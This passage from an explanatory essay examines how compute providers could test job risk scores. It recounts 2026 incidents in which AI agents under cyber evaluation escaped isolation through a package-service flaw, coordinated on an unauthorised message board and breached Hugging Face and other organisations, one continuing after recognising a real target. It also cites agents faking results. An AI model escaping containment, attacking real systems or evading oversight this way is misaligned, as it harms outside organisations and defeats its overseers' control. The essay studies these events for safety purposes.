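| A victim or the police name the customer | Months or years | It covers only harm that somebody noticed and traced |

The choice of which jobs to label matters as much as the choice of label. If reviewers examine only flagged jobs, they will miss every harmful job that the score did not flag. In the illustrative case, the provider's records would show a detection rate of 100%, although the true rate was 23.1%. If the provider instead refused all flagged jobs without review and waited for complaints, it would hear only about harmful jobs that the score had missed, and the detection rate would appear to be zero.

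A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions learns to imitate the reviewers. That can save money, but high accuracy then means only that the classifier agrees with them. If reviewers routinely clear polite messages written in the voice of a bank, approving the fraud ring's dataset will count as correct.

### Drift and customers who adapt

Even a good test goes out of date as customers adopt new models and packages, and as criminals find new uses for them. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *TESSERACT* with about 129,000 Android apps from three years. They showed that malware detectors had often looked better in published tests than they would have in use. This was partly because researchers had trained the detectors on apps newer than some of those in the test, which gave the detectors information about the future, and partly because the tests contained an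 unrealistic share of malware.

A provider can avoid the first error by developing the score on jobs submitted up to June, say, and testing it on later jobs. But it can't spend ten years collecting 96 harmful jobs, because the early ones would be weak evidence about the present. EPSS v5, for example, appeared only 15 months after v4.

Customers may also change their behaviour because of the score. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who publishes a scoring rule, which people respond to, and then sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The simplest way to update the rule is to retrain it on the accepted cases, but those cases no longer represent everyone who applied.

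Suppose a provider refuses jobs whose training examples name a bank other than the account holder. A fraud ring gets approval by leaving the name out and adding it after training. If nobody traces the fraud to the job, the provider's records will make datasets without a bank's name look safe. Contractors who name the bank they work for will continue to get high risk scores. Each round of retraining on these records could make the score less useful, even as the provider's own figures showed it improving.

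Keeping the rule secret slows this process but doesn't stop it, since customers can learn from refusals.

### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies published unusually detailed reports, which can help identify what information a pre-run score could have used.

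OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI says it had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had run the models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

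METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the incidents began with a configuration error. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, although one carried on after recognising that its target was real.

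Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to the three breaches, or about one in 23,500. Measured base rates for harmful jobs are rare, and this one is less than half the rate in the illustrative case. It may not apply to ordinary compute jobs, which don't instruct a model to break into a computer. The review may also have missed some harmful runs.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic identified all three only on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. A provider relying on victims' complaints would have recorded all six runs as harmless.

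Even counting the harm is difficult. The OECD's public incident register has a single entry for the breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), although they comprised three incidents and six runs. In OpenAI's case, a provider would have to decide whether the harmful job was the whole evaluation, each of the 700 agents, or only the few that made the decisive discoveries.

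### What purpose, code and permissions would have shown

The table applies three kinds of pre-run evidence to both cases, and adds the record of earlier jobs.

| Evidence | OpenAI's evaluation | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | True: measure the ability to attack software | True: measure the ability to attack software |
| Code | A program that starts agents and gives them tools and tasks | Much the same |
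| Network permissions | No direct internet access, but access to a shared package service | No internet access according to the instructions, but an open connection in practice |
| Earlier jobs | Several serious warnings from May onwards | No warning that anyone had noticed |

The declared purpose would have been enough to flag both, because any sensible score would rate a job as high risk if it asks a powerful model to attack computers with its safeguards off. But the same rule would have flagged all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, or about 23,500 for each harmful one. At $100 per review, that would have cost about $14 million. A provider could greatly reduce the cost by reviewing each test environment once instead of every run in it.

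The code would have added little, because the agents chose their harmful actions during the run. A reviewer who read the program beforehand would not have found an attack on Hugging Face in it. This is an extreme case of a program whose behaviour depends on the model it loads.

Checking permissions would have helped most in Anthropic's case. The declaration said the tests had no internet access, but the actual settings allowed it. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each test could have exposed the contradiction in seconds. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Reading only the declared permissions would have made matters worse, because a job declared to have no internet access would get a lower risk score.

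In OpenAI's case, the permissions matched the plan. Many harmless jobs also need software packages, so access to the package service would not have stood out. A careful reviewer might have asked whether the service could reach the internet, but could not have known about the undiscovered flaw.

The most informative evidence was the history of earlier jobs. OpenAI reports that agents first tried to misuse the package service during training in early May, and that some had reached the internet through it by 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the service to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline, made repairs, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw to get out.

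A score that counted incidents in similar jobs would have been very high on 7 July, but somebody would have had to connect reports from several teams to calculate it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. A commercial provider might find this even harder, because it normally can't read what happens inside its customers' jobs.

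### Why the warnings look clearer now

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that some signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Both accounts can be true. The package service stands out to anyone who knows how the agents escaped, but before July it was one of many things that could have gone wrong.

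The incident reports also mostly cover runs that ended badly. An alert like the one on 27 June is strong evidence only if such alerts are rare in harmless runs. If OpenAI's staff saw dozens of them a month and nearly all came from harmless runs, their advice was more reasonable than it now appears.

A fairer back-test would fix the scoring rules first. It would then mix the harmful runs with a random sample of others from the same months and remove any information that wasn't available at the time. The assessors would need to be unaware of the outcomes, which is difficult with incidents this famous. A language model trained after July might also recognise the incidents.

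METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The team did not investigate the warnings from May, so the information about them comes from OpenAI's own account.

Two cases are also far too few to measure a detection rate. Even if a score had flagged both, its true detection rate could be as low as 22%. Both companies were testing their own models, so the cases are weak evidence about a stranger who rents eight chips.

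### A test that a provider could run

Some parts of a score are still possible to test at a reasonable cost. A provider could do the following over one year:

1. Write down in advance what counts as harm, how long to wait for it, which version of the score to test and where the threshold lies.
2. Score every job without letting the score affect any decision. Existing checks continue, including a review of every request for controlled virus data.
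3. Send all flagged jobs and a random sample of the others to reviewers, without telling them which are which.
4. Ask a separate team to design at least 96 different harmful jobs and submit them among the real ones. Because the score is calculated before a job starts, the provider can stop these jobs without running them.
5. For another year, try to match complaints, closed accounts and incident reports to particular jobs. Compare each confirmed harmful job with about ten harmless ones of the same type, size and month, as in a case-control study.
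6. Repeat the test on newer jobs, with a new set of planted ones, whenever the score or the threshold changes.

Scoring jobs without acting on the scores avoids most of the selective labels problem, since no job is refused because of its score. It exposes the public to no more risk than the provider's existing practice, unless a reviewer recognises a harmful job and nobody stops it. The provider should therefore act on what the reviewers find and record the original score.

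In the illustrative case, reviewers would examine about 1,000 flagged jobs and perhaps 3,000 others, at a cost of $400,000. The false-positive rate would be the most certain result. If the reviewers were right, the provider would know it to within a tenth of a percentage point, based on about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 jobs.

Precision would be much less certain. If reviewers confirmed two harmful jobs among the 1,000, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. That range includes the 0.2% threshold at which a $100 review becomes worthwhile, so the provider still wouldn't know whether to review flagged jobs.

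Reviewers would learn even less about missed harm from the random sample. If they found nothing harmful among 3,000 unflagged jobs, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of one harmful job in 1,000. There could still be 99 harmful jobs among the 99,000 unflagged ones, although the illustrative case has about eight.

The planted jobs would give the detection rate to within 10 percentage points, but only for harmful jobs like those the team invented. Real criminals may be more careful or may try things the team didn't think of. The team should not include anyone who built the score, because they would tend to plant jobs they had already prepared for.

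Providers could learn more by sharing confirmed cases. Ten providers of this size would together receive about 100 harmful jobs a year, enough to measure a detection rate if they could find every one. They would have to agree on a definition of harm and protect their customers' privacy.

Some of this work has begun for AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That is less than half of 96, and some of the 44 would not count as harmful compute jobs.

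None of this would prove that using the score reduces harm. Suppose the provider receives an average of 10 harmful jobs a year, the agent flags 2.3 of them on average, and reviewers stop 80% of those. The number that run would fall from 10 to about eight a year, but it would vary by about three from year to year by chance. To detect the difference reliably, the provider would need about 40 years of data without the score and another 40 with it. It would also have to find out whether the people it stopped had taken their jobs to another provider.

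Scores are even harder to test against very rare disasters. To show that a kind of job has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a provider would have to observe three million such jobs without a catastrophe. Few customers ever ask for controlled virus data, so a provider is unlikely to see that many jobs that use it.
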